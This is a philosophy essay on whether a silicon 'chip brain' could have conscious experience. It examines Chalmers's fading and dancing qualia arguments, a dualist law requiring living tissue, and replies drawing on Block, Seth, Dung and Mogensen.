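Neither the argument nor the principle it supports settles whether anyone could build the chips. Chalmers thinks a merely technical obstacle, such as a lack of space inside the skull, would make little difference to the principle. Gradual replacement is surely possible between *some* pairs of systems, and it would be odd if invariance held for those pairs but not for others.

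The argument depends more on the premise about fading than on the one about sudden loss. A neural law implies sudden loss only if it contains a sharp threshold. A law in which experience weakens as the neurons dwindle, such as Pautz's formula for pain, needs no threshold and no break in nature. Chalmers's only objection to such a law is that it would make Joe wrong about what he feels. Someone already inclined to believe the role law will find this a good further reason to believe it, but someone who suspects that neurons matter will expect people in Joe's condition to be wrong, and can't learn otherwise by asking them.

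## Switching between a neural circuit and a chip

A dualist can accept the conclusion of the fading qualia argument, that a chip brain has experiences, and still think the material matters. On this view, functional organisation settles whether a system has any experience, and the realiser settles what the experience is like. Let G be the functional organisation of a human brain whose owner is looking at a ripe tomato. Two laws might then hold:

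- Anything with organisation G, and with neurons as its realisers, has an experience of red.
- Anything with organisation G, and with silicon chips as its realisers, has an experience of blue.

A chip brain governed by the second law would have what philosophers call inverted experience, or "inverted qualia", but it would still call the tomato red, match it with strawberries and deny that it looked anything like the sky. Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan argued in the 1980s that functional isomorphs could differ in this way. Chalmers finds the idea intelligible but denies that the actual laws of nature permit it.

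### Turning the colour circle

Replacing neurons one at a time does not refute these laws, because the systems partway through the replacement need not be wrong about anything. Hues can be arranged in a circle, with red, yellow, green and blue a quarter-turn apart in that order. Suppose that all the subject's colour experiences shift nine degrees round this circle for every tenth of the brain that surgeons replace. Halfway through, tomatoes look purple and lemons look orange. By the end, tomatoes look blue, lemons look red, lettuces look yellow and the sky looks green.

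If the circle is symmetrical enough, the distances between the colours never change. So the subject halfway along, unlike Joe in the fading argument, sees colours as vivid and as varied as he claims. He differs from other people only in which colour he calls "red", and anyone who believes in inverted experience already accepts such differences.

Chalmers says that such a series preserves the structure of experience throughout, which is true if the colour circle rotates but not for every inversion. Exchanging red and green while leaving yellow and blue alone produces a mirror image of the circle, which no rotation can produce. If the change were gradual, red and green would both look grey at some stage, unless the subject passed through colours that no human has seen. At the grey stage, the subject would make the same kind of mistake as Joe, claiming to see a difference that was absent from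 his experience. So gradual replacement counts against some inversions, but not against the general idea that the realiser fixes the quality.

### A spare circuit and a switch

Chalmers designed a second thought experiment, the dancing qualia argument, to deal with inversion. It requires two systems that are physically very similar but have noticeably different experiences. He finds them by considering a series of systems in which chips have replaced none of the original brain's neurons, then 10 per cent, then 20 per cent, and so on up to all of them. The first system sees red and the last, ten steps later, sees blue. If every step were too small to notice, red and blue would be only ten unnoticeable steps apart, but they are much further apart than that. So at least one pair of neighbouring systems has noticeably different experiences, although the two differ in only a tenth of their parts.

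Chalmers imagines that he is one of these two systems and calls the other Bill. He sees the apple on his desk as red and, to make the example vivid, supposes that Bill sees it as blue. The only relevant physical difference is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one. Chalmers then imagines that surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in his head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they go through corresponding states, but a switch determines which one can affect the rest of the brain at any given time.

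Before the switch is flipped, Chalmers presumably still sees red, since the new circuit has no effect on him. Afterwards, he differs physically from Bill only in having a disconnected piece of neural tissue, which the surgeons could destroy. Since Bill sees blue, Chalmers must now see blue too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, his experience of the apple alternates between red and blue.

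Yet he notices nothing, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of his brain exactly what the neural circuit would have sent. He doesn't flinch, exclaim or lose his train of thought. As in the case of Searle's patient, Chalmers sees no room for a new thought, such as that his colours had just flipped, unless a soul does the thinking. So a rational person stares at an apple and cannot tell that its apparent colour is changing completely. Chalmers rejects this, and with it the assumption that the material that realises the circuit fixes the quality of experience.

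Chalmers's argument guarantees only a smaller change than the one from red to blue. If the colour circle turns by nine degrees at each interval, Bill sees a slightly purplish red, and it would be much less shocking if he failed to notice. Chalmers answers that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, so one switch could exchange all the relevant tissue and produce the whole inversion at once.

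Chalmers does not want to enlarge the switched region much beyond a tenth of the brain. If the switch replaced half, one could say it had created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Even replacing 20 or 25 per cent at a time, which he thinks might be safe, would leave four or five steps between the brain and the chip brain. The laws of nature could then still allow two shades of dark red to be swapped if they were only four or five unnoticeable steps apart. Chalmers finds it odd that small inversions should be possible and large ones not, but he doesn't think it would matter much if this were so.

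Some other laws also escape the argument. If a circuit's speed determined the colour, flipping the switch could not reveal this, because a circuit much faster than the brain around it would not work there. Nor could the switch reveal a law that depended on the past, such as one by which someone born in the northern hemisphere saw red where a physically identical twin from the southern hemisphere saw green, because flipping it does not change where anyone was born. An inversion at the edge of the visual field might also go unnoticed for lack of attention, although the colour would presumably have to flip back whenever the person attended to it. Chalmers regards all these laws as arbitrary.

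He also suggests that somebody could in principle carry out the experiment. He expects he would report a constant red, become more convinced that organisation determines experience, and have evidence that would be hard to dispute seriously. But his report would not support that conclusion, because people who think that silicon turns red into blue also predict that he would report a constant red. They agree that his organisation settles what he says.

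The argument depends instead on the principle that "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change", at least if one is rational and paying attention. Schwitzgebel has questioned this principle by citing change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. For example, some people do not notice when the person they are talking to is replaced during a brief interruption. People who miss a change can usually find it once told where to look, but no instruction would help Chalmers find the change from red to blue. His error is therefore not an example of change blindness, although change blindness makes it less surprising.

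### Whether colours are changing already

Chalmers adds that if realisers mattered, our experiences might be changing all the time. The molecules in a brain are always moving and being replaced. Evolution has made the functional properties of the brain's mechanisms fairly robust because an animal's survival depends on them, but no such pressure kept the other properties constant. If colour experience depended on those other properties, a tomato that looked red to you a minute ago might look blue now.

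Someone who accepts that a switch could change the colours unnoticed can't give the likely reply, that they would have noticed. Chalmers sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should alter experience when a change within the neurons does not. He thinks the only principled distinction is between changes that affect function and changes that don't.

A good reply is that a law can depend on the type of realiser without depending on its exact molecular state. A copper wire conducts electricity much better than a glass one, whichever copper atoms it contains. In the same way, the law for red might require neurons without requiring particular molecules inside them. A neuron that has replaced all its water and most of its proteins is still a neuron, so under such a law the ordinary turnover of molecules would leave the experience of red unchanged, while a switch to a silicon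 chip would change it.

A defender of such a law has to choose a type broad enough to cover everything that normally happens in a healthy brain and narrow enough to exclude chips. If the law required an exact concentration of some chemical that varied from hour to hour, the colours would vary too. Many types fall between those limits, and a boundary can be principled without being functional, as the boundary between copper and glass is. But the defender is still left with a basic law that mentions neurons, and with all the objections that Smart and Schaffer raised to such laws.

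The reply shows that our experiences could be stable even if realisers matter, but not that they are. A law with a narrower type would produce the same reports, and nobody could rule it out by attending carefully to their own experience. The defender has to say that a law about neurons in general is simpler than one on which experienced colours change with every small chemical fluctuation. That is reasonable, and Chalmers himself appeals to simplicity when he dismisses laws that mention Australians or the distance to a star.

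### A change in experience and an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accept Chalmers's dualism for the sake of argument. They also agree that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before a person's eyes while he reported no change. But they deny that the switch would produce that situation.

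In van Heuveln and colleagues' version, the switch connects a man, Bob, either to his own visual cortex or to a silicon copy of it. They call Bob's body and brain with the original cortex CarboBob, and the same body and brain with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. When someone flips the switch, SiliBob takes over from CarboBob, so the experience changes, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences a change. Similarly, when one radio announcer replaces another at midnight, the voice on the air changes, but neither announcer's voice does. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of equivocating between a change in experience from one system to the next and an experience of change in a single system.

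They suggest that the confusion comes from imagining an inner eye. Chalmers once wrote of red and blue dancing before the system's "inner eye", as if the visual cortex delivered colours to a spectator in the rest of the brain. But the rest of the brain does not see anything without a visual cortex.

To remove the spectator, they change the story so that each flip instantly creates a copy of the whole brain in the other material and destroys the old brain. The new silicon brain would be exactly the same if there had never been a carbon one, so there is no reason to expect its owner to notice the difference between his blue apple and somebody's earlier red one. They claim that the original case does not differ in any way that matters.

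Chalmers limits the replacement to one-tenth of the brain so that the subject stays the same. Replacing an entire brain in an instant may well end one subject and begin another, but replacing a small piece of visual cortex probably does not, since people survive the complete loss of such pieces. Chalmers has replied along these lines, and is willing to reduce the figure to 5 per cent or less. If Bob is the same subject before and after the flip, then his own experience has changed. Someone who believes in souls would ask whether the same soul remains attached to Bob's body, and it would be strange if a small operation on the visual cortex brought in a new one.

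The charge of equivocation also seems to mistake what Chalmers finds absurd. He thinks the opposing view is hard to believe because it implies that Bob doesn't notice the change, so he isn't claiming that Bob experiences the change in the sense of noticing it. Van Heuveln and colleagues prefer not to count subjects at all, because philosophers disagree about whether a person's identity depends on material or on organisation. But Chalmers's argument need only assume that a person can survive a small replacement, which both sides can accept.

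Greenberg (1998), in *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance" and his "dancing qualia"*, also concludes that the thought experiments fail to support organisational invariance, but allows that the principle is intelligible and could be true. Van Heuveln and colleagues likewise take no position on whether it is true.

### Remembering the apple as blue

Their other objection, about memory, is more damaging. To notice that the apple has changed colour, Bob has to compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. But a dualist thinks that experiences are not physical, so Bob's brain cannot store the earlier experience of red and compare it directly with the present experience of blue. It can store only physical traces, and the psychophysical laws determine what he experiences when his brain uses them.

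van Heuveln and colleagues propose that remembering how something looked reactivates some of the mechanisms that were at work when the person saw it, and they report that psychologists have evidence for this. In Bob's case, those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, which is the part that the switch exchanges. After the flip, then, the apple looks blue to him and he also remembers it as blue. He makes the comparison properly and finds no difference.

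This explains why the principle about noticing changes could be reliable in ordinary life and still fail here. When someone replaces a red apple with a green one, the present experience changes but the memory of the earlier one doesn't, so the two differ. The switch changes both the present experience and the remembered one. All our evidence that attentive people notice large changes comes from ordinary cases. Chalmers could insist that experience and thought would still be badly mismatched, but the mismatch is now quite limited. At any moment, Bob is right that the apple has the same colour as the strawberry beside it, and he is wrong only in thinking that its colour looked the same a moment ago.

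The objection is weaker if the memory of a colour depends partly on tissue outside the switched circuit. Bob might then remember red while seeing the apple as blue, and judge that the two matched. That is harder to believe, because he would be wrong about two experiences he was having at once. His report would still be the same, because the switch does not change the output of whatever physical process produces reports about memory.

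### How much is left of the argument

In 1995 Chalmers ranked the dancing argument above the fading one. Because the switch acts at once while the subject is watching, he thought the failure to notice was much harder to accept than Joe's condition. The dancing argument also covers the case where a chip brain has no experience at all. A switch at some point in the series would then turn vivid colours into faint ones and back again, and the subject would miss this just as they would miss a change of hue. Mogensen reports that Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and now considers the fading argument stronger.

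The memory objection supports this new ranking, whether or not it influenced him. Joe is mistaken about the experience he is having now, so his error doesn't depend on memory. But the fading argument can't replace the other one, since it gives no general reason to think that a tomato looks the same to the chip brain as to the person it copies. The case against inverted experience is therefore weaker than the case against an unfeeling chip brain.

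Part of that case still holds, because the switch can be set up so that memory plays no role. Each half of the brain handles the opposite side of the visual field. Suppose the switch controls only the colour circuit in the right half, and Bob is looking at a large red wall. If what a circuit is made of determines how colours look, then after the flip the left side of the wall looks blue to him and the right side red. Bob says, and on a functional account believes, that the wall is the same colour all over. He sees both colours at once, so he doesn't have to recall an earlier experience, and it doesn't matter whether he is the same person as before.

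The same thing would happen in the gradual series if surgeons finished one half of the brain before starting on the other. The systems in the middle would then be wrong about the structure of their experience, as Joe is. The colour circle can turn without causing this error only if the colours turn together across the whole visual field.

Someone who thinks that realisers fix the quality of experience can avoid this result by making the quality depend on the whole brain, for example on its overall proportion of neurons to chips. The wall would then look a single colour at every stage, perhaps purple. But chips in a part of the brain that handles smell would affect how the wall looked, even though they sent the visual cortex the same signals neurons would have sent. Alternatively, they can keep the law local and accept that Bob could look straight at a two-coloured wall and fail to see that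 it had two colours. Both options are consistent, but the role law doesn't require either.

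## A law that requires living tissue as well as organisation

Few people who doubt that a chip brain could feel pain think that living neurons are enough for pain. Under a general anaesthetic, a patient's neurons stay alive and the patient feels nothing. The mixed law fits this case because it has two conditions:

*For any x, if x has functional organisation F, and living tissue realises F in x, then x has experience E.*

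The earlier version of this law required the realisers to be neurons. "Living tissue" is a broader category that would include the cells of an alien animal with nothing we would call a neuron. It is also compatible with recent proposals about biology that don't single out neurons.

From here on, "the mixed law" means this law plus the claim that no other law produces experience. Without that claim, the law would not rule out pain in a chip brain.

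*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) quotes advice that Chalmers gave biological theorists in 2010. The physical condition in their law should include whatever internal processes a functionalist would require, "plus further specifications", such as a biological realiser. This seems sensible. A law that mentioned only the kind of tissue could not explain why a toothache feels different from the smell of coffee, since both involve the same kind of tissue. The organisation can explain that difference, leaving the kind of tissue to determine whether there is any experience at all.

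### Which link between life and experience matters

Saad looks for the claim about biology at the root of disagreements about experience in machines. A discovery about human brains would not settle them. Suppose neuroscientists found that human pain always comes with one particular neural state. That state might also always come with a certain functional state, and the functional state might be what matters. Or silicon might have a state that no human can be in and that also brings pain.

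Biological supervenience is a far stronger claim. It holds that every experience has a biological state that is enough, under the laws of nature, to produce it. This rules out experience in silicon, but so do weaker views. The mixed law, for example, also rules it out, but its condition is partly functional, so Saad would class the law as a hybrid.

Saad settles on what he calls the *biological requirement*: given the actual laws of nature, only things with biological states have experiences. He counts a soul as having the states of the body it interacts with, so that the requirement can hold for substance dualists too. Every view that denies experience to machines on purely biological grounds implies the requirement, which is neutral about what experience is. Saad describes a biological dualism on which experiences are as fundamental as physical states, and biological states produce them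 according to laws of nature. This dualism leaves no more room for experience in silicon than the theory that experiences are brain states.

The mixed law implies the biological requirement, but one can accept the requirement without the law. Someone who believes the role law might do so because they think only a living brain can produce organisation F. Everything in pain would then contain living tissue, although the law for pain doesn't mention it. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes a similar position as one flavour of biological naturalism: computers of familiar kinds can't reach some broad sort of functional or behavioural sophistication that experience requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. If a similar limit applied to every non-living system, the role law and the mixed law would have the same consequences in every case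 that nature permits. Their consequences differ only if chips can copy what neurons do, so we will assume for now that they can.

### Comb jellies and the case for realisers

The best-known recent case that realisers matter is Ned Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (online 2025, print 2026). According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks that many theories of consciousness are "meat neutral", meaning that they tie experience to computations and ignore what carries the computations out. He thinks they therefore neglect the possibility that experience depends on "subcomputational" processes, the biological mechanisms underneath.

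In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block compares experience with freezing and reasoning. A machine can carry out the computations that describe a liquid turning into a crystalline solid without anything in the machine freezing. Reasoning is arguably different, because a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning may well be reasoning. Block says we don't know whether experience is more like freezing or reasoning. To decide whether other kinds of beings have experiences, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, using either our computations or the mechanisms beneath them. He sees no reason to favour either, and gives each 50 per cent when he has to assign probabilities.

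His most concrete suggestion concerns chemistry. Signals in our brains are electrical within a cell and mostly chemical between cells. Comb jellies, which may have been the earliest animals, have an almost purely electrical nervous system for at least one stage of their lives, with chemical synapses only where it meets the senses and the muscles. Block calls them an evolutionary dead end, since they did not lead to more complex animals, whereas the electrochemical line led to us. He speculates that electrochemical processing may be what made experience possible. (He also says that the evidence on which animals came first is in flux. And an animal that has survived for so long is a dead end only in a rather special sense.)

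Even if Block is right about the history, it gives little support to the mixed law. He suggests that chemical synapses might be good for inhibition and learning. But electrical synapses can inhibit too, and if brains need chemistry to learn, then chemistry improves their functional organisation. A defender of the role law would expect animals with a better organisation to become more complex, and their experiences to become richer as a result. The history would favour the mixed law only if it showed that chemistry affected experience other than through function, and it is hard to see how it could show that.

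Block also says that what counts in his hypothesis is the mechanism, and that he is "not a substrate dependence person". Neurons use particular ions, but he thinks something made of other materials might work in a similar way. A dualist who followed him would replace "living tissue" in the law with "an electrochemical mechanism", and an artificial device that used the right mechanism would then satisfy it.

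The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that experience depends on our being living organisms. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels (2026) summarises a related essay by Seth as an argument that consciousness is inseparable from life. Others disagree about how much Seth thinks the material itself matters. Block takes Seth to hold that the material is the important thing, while *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes to him an intermediate view called "substrate flexibility".

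Neither Block nor Seth argues from dualism. Block is a physicalist who told Carroll that dualism "just introduces some religion or mystery" and leaves the hard problem unsolved. Closer To Truth's *Block's Biological Reductionism* quotes him proposing the electrochemical character of brains as a candidate for a neurobiological reduction of consciousness. Gardels describes Seth as a leading proponent of a materialist theory.

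A dualist can still use biological identity theorists' proposals about which physical conditions go with experience, since these can fill the physical side of a psychophysical law as easily as one side of an identity. A dualist can also accept their complaint that many theorists have assumed, without showing it, that the material makes no difference. But a dualist can't accept their claim that an experience *is* a biological process, and this matters when chips replace neurons one by one.

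Rejecting the idea that the right computations are enough for experience doesn't establish the mixed law either. A machine could still have experiences according to some versions of functionalism that don't involve computation, and according to some views that aren't functionalist at all. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* makes this point against Seth, citing replies to him by Leonard Dung and David Reichert.

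### Why evidence from humans leaves the odds alone

Every human being whose experiences anyone has studied has had both the organisation and the tissue. That makes the evidence useless for choosing between the role law and the mixed law, however much of it there is. Bayes's rule shows why. It gives the odds of one hypothesis against another after some evidence has come in:

*odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the role law is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the mixed law is true)*

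The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone treads on a drawing pin and reports a sharp pain. If the role law is true, this person's organisation guarantees the pain, and the probability of such a report is, say, 0.99. If the mixed law is true, the same organisation in living tissue guarantees the same pain, and the probability is again 0.99. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1.

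Someone who starts with even odds between the role law and the mixed law, as Block does, therefore still has even odds afterwards, and someone who thought the role law four times as likely still thinks so. A million more cases wouldn't change the odds, because each case multiplies them by 1. Brain scans don't change them either, and nor does what you know first-hand about your own toothaches, since you too are made of living tissue. Dung argues in *Consciousness without biology* that brain imaging can't show whether experience requires biology, because "all humans are biological creatures".

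Such evidence can still help distinguish the mixed law from some other laws. Under a cruder law, for example, any living human brain has experiences, whatever its organisation. Suppose a patient comes round from a deep anaesthetic and reports nothing. With invented numbers, let the probability of this report be 0.95 on the mixed law and only 0.19 on the crude law, under which the patient must have felt something and forgotten it. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the report multiplies the odds of the mixed law against the crude law by 5. Anaesthetics can separate these two laws because they change the brain's organisation but leave its tissue alive. Separating the mixed law from the role law would require changing the tissue while keeping the organisation.

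A law that requires only functional organisation and a mixed law that also requires living tissue disagree about whether a chip brain can have a toothache. But the chip brain would complain of one under either law, so the likelihood ratio for its complaint is 1, and the complaint doesn't favour either law. If the chip brain does have a toothache, the mixed law is false, but the chip brain can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. If the mixed law is true, the chip brain has no experience from which to discover that.

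Animals can't show whether living tissue is necessary either, because they vary in organisation but are all alive. Block suggests that theorists who stress computation will tend to favour clever machines over insects as candidates for experience, and that those who stress realisers will tend to favour insects. The mixed law is strict because it requires both living tissue and the right organisation. It excludes the machine, and it may also exclude the insect, which has the tissue but may lack the organisation.

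### Where to draw the line

Because the likelihood ratio is 1, the choice between the laws depends entirely on their prior probabilities. The role law is shorter, because the mixed law repeats all of it and adds a clause about tissue. That clause explains nothing that anyone has observed, so dualists who want basic laws to be simple have a reason to leave it out. It is unclear how strong this reason is, because both laws already contain the organisation of a whole human brain, which is complex.

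The more serious objection is that the law draws an arbitrary line around living tissue. Chalmers puts being biological in the same class as being Australian. That comparison is unfair, since a great deal goes on in tissue that doesn't go on in chips. But *Does consciousness require biology?* points out that any realiser of a role itself plays some lower-level causal role. Whatever tissue *does*, such as regulating its own chemistry, could therefore go into a role law at a finer grain, as the effects of neurotransmitters could. If a defender of the mixed law points instead to what tissue *is*, apart from anything it does, it becomes hard to say why that should affect what is felt.

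Block answers that if we keep moving to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the physical world consists of information. That may be right, but it doesn't obviously support a law that requires living tissue. At the lowest level, a neuron and a chip are made of the same basic kinds of particles. They differ in how those particles are arranged and how they behave, and a functionalist can try to capture at least the behaviour.

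I don't think this refutes the mixed law. A basic law has to mention something, and when we reach a basic law there is no further answer to the question of why nature cares about that thing and not another. The same is true of the role law. Still, the defender has to choose a clause, and there are many on offer: neurons, carbon-based cells, anything with a metabolism, electrochemical signalling. They all fit the evidence equally well and disagree about cases. An artificial brain that signalled with ions but had no metabolism would satisfy the last and fail the others. So the 50 per cent that Block gives to realisers belongs to the whole family of such laws, and each member can have only a share of it. (The role law comes in versions too, one for each grain at which we might describe the brain, so its 50 per cent has to be shared out as well.)

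"They're Made of Meat", a short story that Block likes to give his students, illustrates the charge of arbitrariness. In it, silicon beings who travel the universe discover us and can't believe that meat thinks. Dung argues along the same lines. If silicon beings devised tests for experience based on their own material, we would fail them. Dung thinks the sensible conclusion is that such tests don't apply to creatures made of something else, and that we should say the same of tests based on neurons.

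That is good advice about tests, but our situation and the silicon beings' are less symmetrical than they look. If the silicon beings have experiences, the mixed law is false and we have drawn the line in the wrong place. If they have none, our line may be right, and they are not drawing conclusions from their own experiences, even if they say they are. The story persuades us partly because we imagine the silicon beings as amazed, and so assume that they have experiences.

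### What an ideal science would conclude

Dung offers an argument that is meant to do better than an appeal to taste in laws. It concerns *psychological duplicates*, systems made of ordinary computer hardware that behave as human beings do in every situation and share our coarse-grained functional organisation. A chip brain, which copies us neuron by neuron, would be an especially exact one. The argument is short:

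1. If an ideal science of consciousness would conclude that some possible artificial systems are conscious, then they are.
2. An ideal science would conclude this about psychological duplicates.
3. So some possible artificial systems are conscious.

"Ideal" here means that the researchers have unlimited time and make no mistakes. They follow what Dung calls the iterative natural kind strategy. They start with rough signs of experience that nearly everyone accepts, such as people's usual ability to tell whether they are conscious of something. They use these signs to find others, such as certain kinds of learning, and then use the signs to correct one another. If many of the signs cluster in one population after another, the researchers infer that a single underlying kind explains the cluster and identify that kind with consciousness.

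A psychological duplicate reports what it sees, tells colours apart, learns and pays attention just as we do, but lacks a neocortex and the brain's electrical rhythms. Dung thinks such researchers would identify consciousness with the functional mechanism we share with the duplicate, because this gives one explanation of the whole cluster in both. A biological theorist could posit two mechanisms for the same abilities, one in us and one in duplicates, but that would be less unified and would leave the match between them unexplained. Or the theorist could accept the common mechanism and say that consciousness is something else, which only living things have. Dung replies that this violates the strategy, which is to identify consciousness with whatever kind explains the cluster.

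A dualist will object to the word "identify". On a dualist view, experience is not identical with any mechanism, functional or biological, so the researchers could at most find the mechanism that experience accompanies. A dualist who favours the mixed law would accept that one functional mechanism explains the reports, the learning and the attention in both cases. This leaves open whether experience accompanies that mechanism everywhere or only in living tissue, and researchers cannot investigate that question with a strategy whose rules already settle it.

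Dung answers the charge that he begs the question by saying that biological theorists can accept each of his starting points: that duplicates are possible, that biological features may be signs of consciousness, and that behaviour is some evidence of it. That is fair, but his later argument against a consciousness distinct from the common mechanism is less convincing. He rules it out partly for the practical reason that, if we don't identify consciousness with the kind behind the cluster, it isn't clear how empirical research could ever tell us which creatures are conscious. But perhaps it couldn't, and Dung allows that his first premise fails if nothing can settle the matter. Since the likelihood ratio is 1, observation, at least, seems unable to settle it.

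The appeal to unified explanation also assumes that experience helps explain behaviour. If physical causes suffice for everything a duplicate does, adding experience explains none of its behaviour. The appeal has more force against a dualist who thinks that experiences cause behaviour. If pain helps to make us wince, a duplicate that winces without pain needs some other cause for the same effect, which looks like the disunity Dung complains of.

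Other dualists are left with a preference for the law with fewer exceptions. In support, Dung adds that verbal report and the ability to tell things apart are closer than neurons to what we ordinarily mean by consciousness. He also thinks it might count for something that most people who lived alongside psychological duplicates would be unshakeably convinced that the duplicates were conscious, though he calls this his most speculative argument. That conviction gives a society a reason to treat duplicates well, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to think that a law of nature has one form rather than another.

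### Indeterminate experience in place of faded experience

The mixed law faces one objection that doesn't depend on simplicity. If we replace a man's neurons with chips one at a time, the law seems to require that his experience either stops at some exact neuron or fades. If it fades, then Joe, the man halfway through the replacement, is badly wrong about what he feels. Mogensen thinks there is a possibility between these two.

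Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain functional organisation of neural tissue, much as water is the liquid phase of H₂O and not of any other drinkable, transparent stuff. On this theory, the vivid experience of the spectator at the basketball game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace the neurons, but it becomes less and less clear whether it still counts as a pattern of *brain* activity, since nobody has fixed how much of a brain must consist of neurons. Halfway through the replacement, there is no fact of the matter about whether it does.

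So it is also indeterminate whether Joe has the spectator's experience. But he definitely has no other experience, because a different experience would be a different pattern, and no other pattern is present. No one in the series sees a washed-out pink. Each either has the full, vivid experience or has none, or it is indeterminate which.

Mogensen illustrates this with a statue. Suppose that a bronze of Aristotle stands on a pedestal, and his admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time, always keeping the statue's shape. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of some other philosopher, or one that looks only faintly like Aristotle.

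On some theories of vagueness, a statement can be more or less true, and Joe's case then changes gradually after all. Imagine every reasonable way of making the word "brain" precise. To have some numbers, suppose that each of these definitions sets a minimum proportion of neurons, and that the minimums are spread evenly from 30 to 70 per cent. The statement "this system has the spectator's experience" is true to the degree that the definitions count the system as a brain:

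| Neurons remaining | Share of definitions on which it is a brain |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | all |
| 60 per cent | three quarters |
| 50 per cent | half |
| 40 per cent | a quarter |
| 20 per cent | none |

Further down the table, it is less true that there is an experience, but any such experience is just as bright.

This is compatible with Chalmers's premise that conscious, rational beings are good judges of their own experience, because nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what he feels. Joe may insist that he is definitely seeing bright red when it isn't definite that he sees anything. But we have no agreed examples of indeterminate experience, so we have no evidence about how well people in that condition judge it.

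Each precise definition of "brain" has a cut-off somewhere, so on each definition there is a last system with the experience, and the next one lacks it. On the theory Mogensen uses, whatever holds on every definition is true. Oddly, it is therefore true that experience stops at some exact neuron, although it isn't true of any particular neuron that it stops there. Epistemicists think that every vague word has a sharp boundary which we can't discover, so for them there is one particular neuron whose replacement ends the experience. Mogensen's comparison with faint handwriting, which still describes the socks as bright yellow until no sentence is left, is meant to reassure both groups that a sudden end need not be absurd.

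### When chips replace only the visual areas

So far, the chips might have replaced neurons at random. Suppose instead that surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information and leave the rest alone. The patterns of neural activity behind Joe's hearing and smell are then intact. It seems to follow that he hears the crowd, smells the food and definitely sees nothing, while sincerely describing the players' shirts. He would then be badly wrong about his experience, much as people with Anton syndrome are, and Chalmers's argument would apply again.

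Mogensen avoids the result that Joe definitely hears without seeing by appealing to a claim he calls *neural holism*. On this view, the activity that carries sound produces an experience of sound only as part of a larger pattern that binds together what the subject sees, hears and smells. In Joe, the chips still contribute visual information to that pattern. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the spectator's entire experience, including seeing the bright red shirts. If it doesn't count, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is also indeterminate whether he sees or hears anything.

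People with a damaged visual cortex are blind but can hear perfectly well, which holism might seem to deny. Mogensen answers that their remaining neurons belong to a larger pattern that lacks visual information. This is still a complete pattern of brain activity, but of a different kind. Joe's larger pattern has all its visual information, some of which arrives through silicon.

Read holistically, the mixed law requires enough living tissue in the brain overall, rather than tissue in any particular place. The visual areas are a limited part of the brain, so a brain with silicon in those areas alone might quite clearly still be a brain. Its owner would then see red in the ordinary way, even though no living cells did the visual processing, a result that some who think living tissue matters may dislike. Someone in whom *only* the visual areas had survived would see nothing. For the same reason,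 the switch in the dancing qualia argument would not change the experience, provided that a brain with a tenth of its parts in silicon definitely counts as a brain.

Mogensen derives holism from the claim that the parts of a person's experience at any moment are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Chalmers accepts this claim, with some caveats, and it would explain why what you see and hear come together in a single experience. On the opposing view, visual experience arises from local activity at the back of the brain, as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme has proposed, and hearing from local activity elsewhere. Block favours something close to Lamme's view. Such local activity needn't be available to the processes behind a person's reports, so anyone who accepts this view has an independent reason to doubt that people are good judges of their own experience, which is the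 other assumption Chalmers needs.

So Chalmers has a problem either way, though Mogensen allows that there may be positions in between. Block can't use the reply from vagueness because he rejects the holism behind it, so he has to say that Joe could be wrong.

### Vague words in a basic law

The reply is much harder for a dualist to use because Mogensen writes throughout about what experience *is*, whereas a dualist holds only that a law connects experience with the brain.

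With the statue, the indeterminacy is harmless because nothing about the metal is in doubt. We could list every atom of bronze and gold, and the only remaining question would be whether to call the result a bronze. If experience is a kind of brain activity, then whether Joe has experiences is the same sort of question, and even all the facts don't settle how to describe him. For a dualist, however, whether Joe feels anything is a further fact, beyond those about neurons and chips, and the vagueness of the word "brain" can hardly leave it open.

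A dualist who wants to keep the mixed law has three ways to say what it does with half a brain:

- The law contains an exact threshold. Perhaps experience requires that at least 53.28 per cent of the parts be living cells. Nothing is indeterminate, but experience then stops suddenly at one neuron, which is the kind of break in the laws that Chalmers objected to.
- The law is graded, so that less tissue brings fainter experience. Then Joe's reds have faded and he is wrong about them.
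- The law really is vague, and in the middle of the series the world itself is unsettled as to whether there is an experience.

Only the last option preserves Mogensen's reply, and vagueness is hard to accept in a basic law. Most specialists already want to remove the vague word "measurement" from von Neumann's collapse law. Saying that the mixed law follows from deeper, more exact laws doesn't help, because those laws would then determine what happens to Joe, either with a threshold or by degrees.

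Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also find it hard to make sense of a borderline experience, since even a faint pain is definitely a pain. Mogensen answers that insisting on this against biological theories is nearly question-begging, because what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. That seems a fair reply to someone attacking an identity theory. A dualist can't give it, because on a dualist view the vagueness of "brain activity" carries over to experience only if a law makes it do so.

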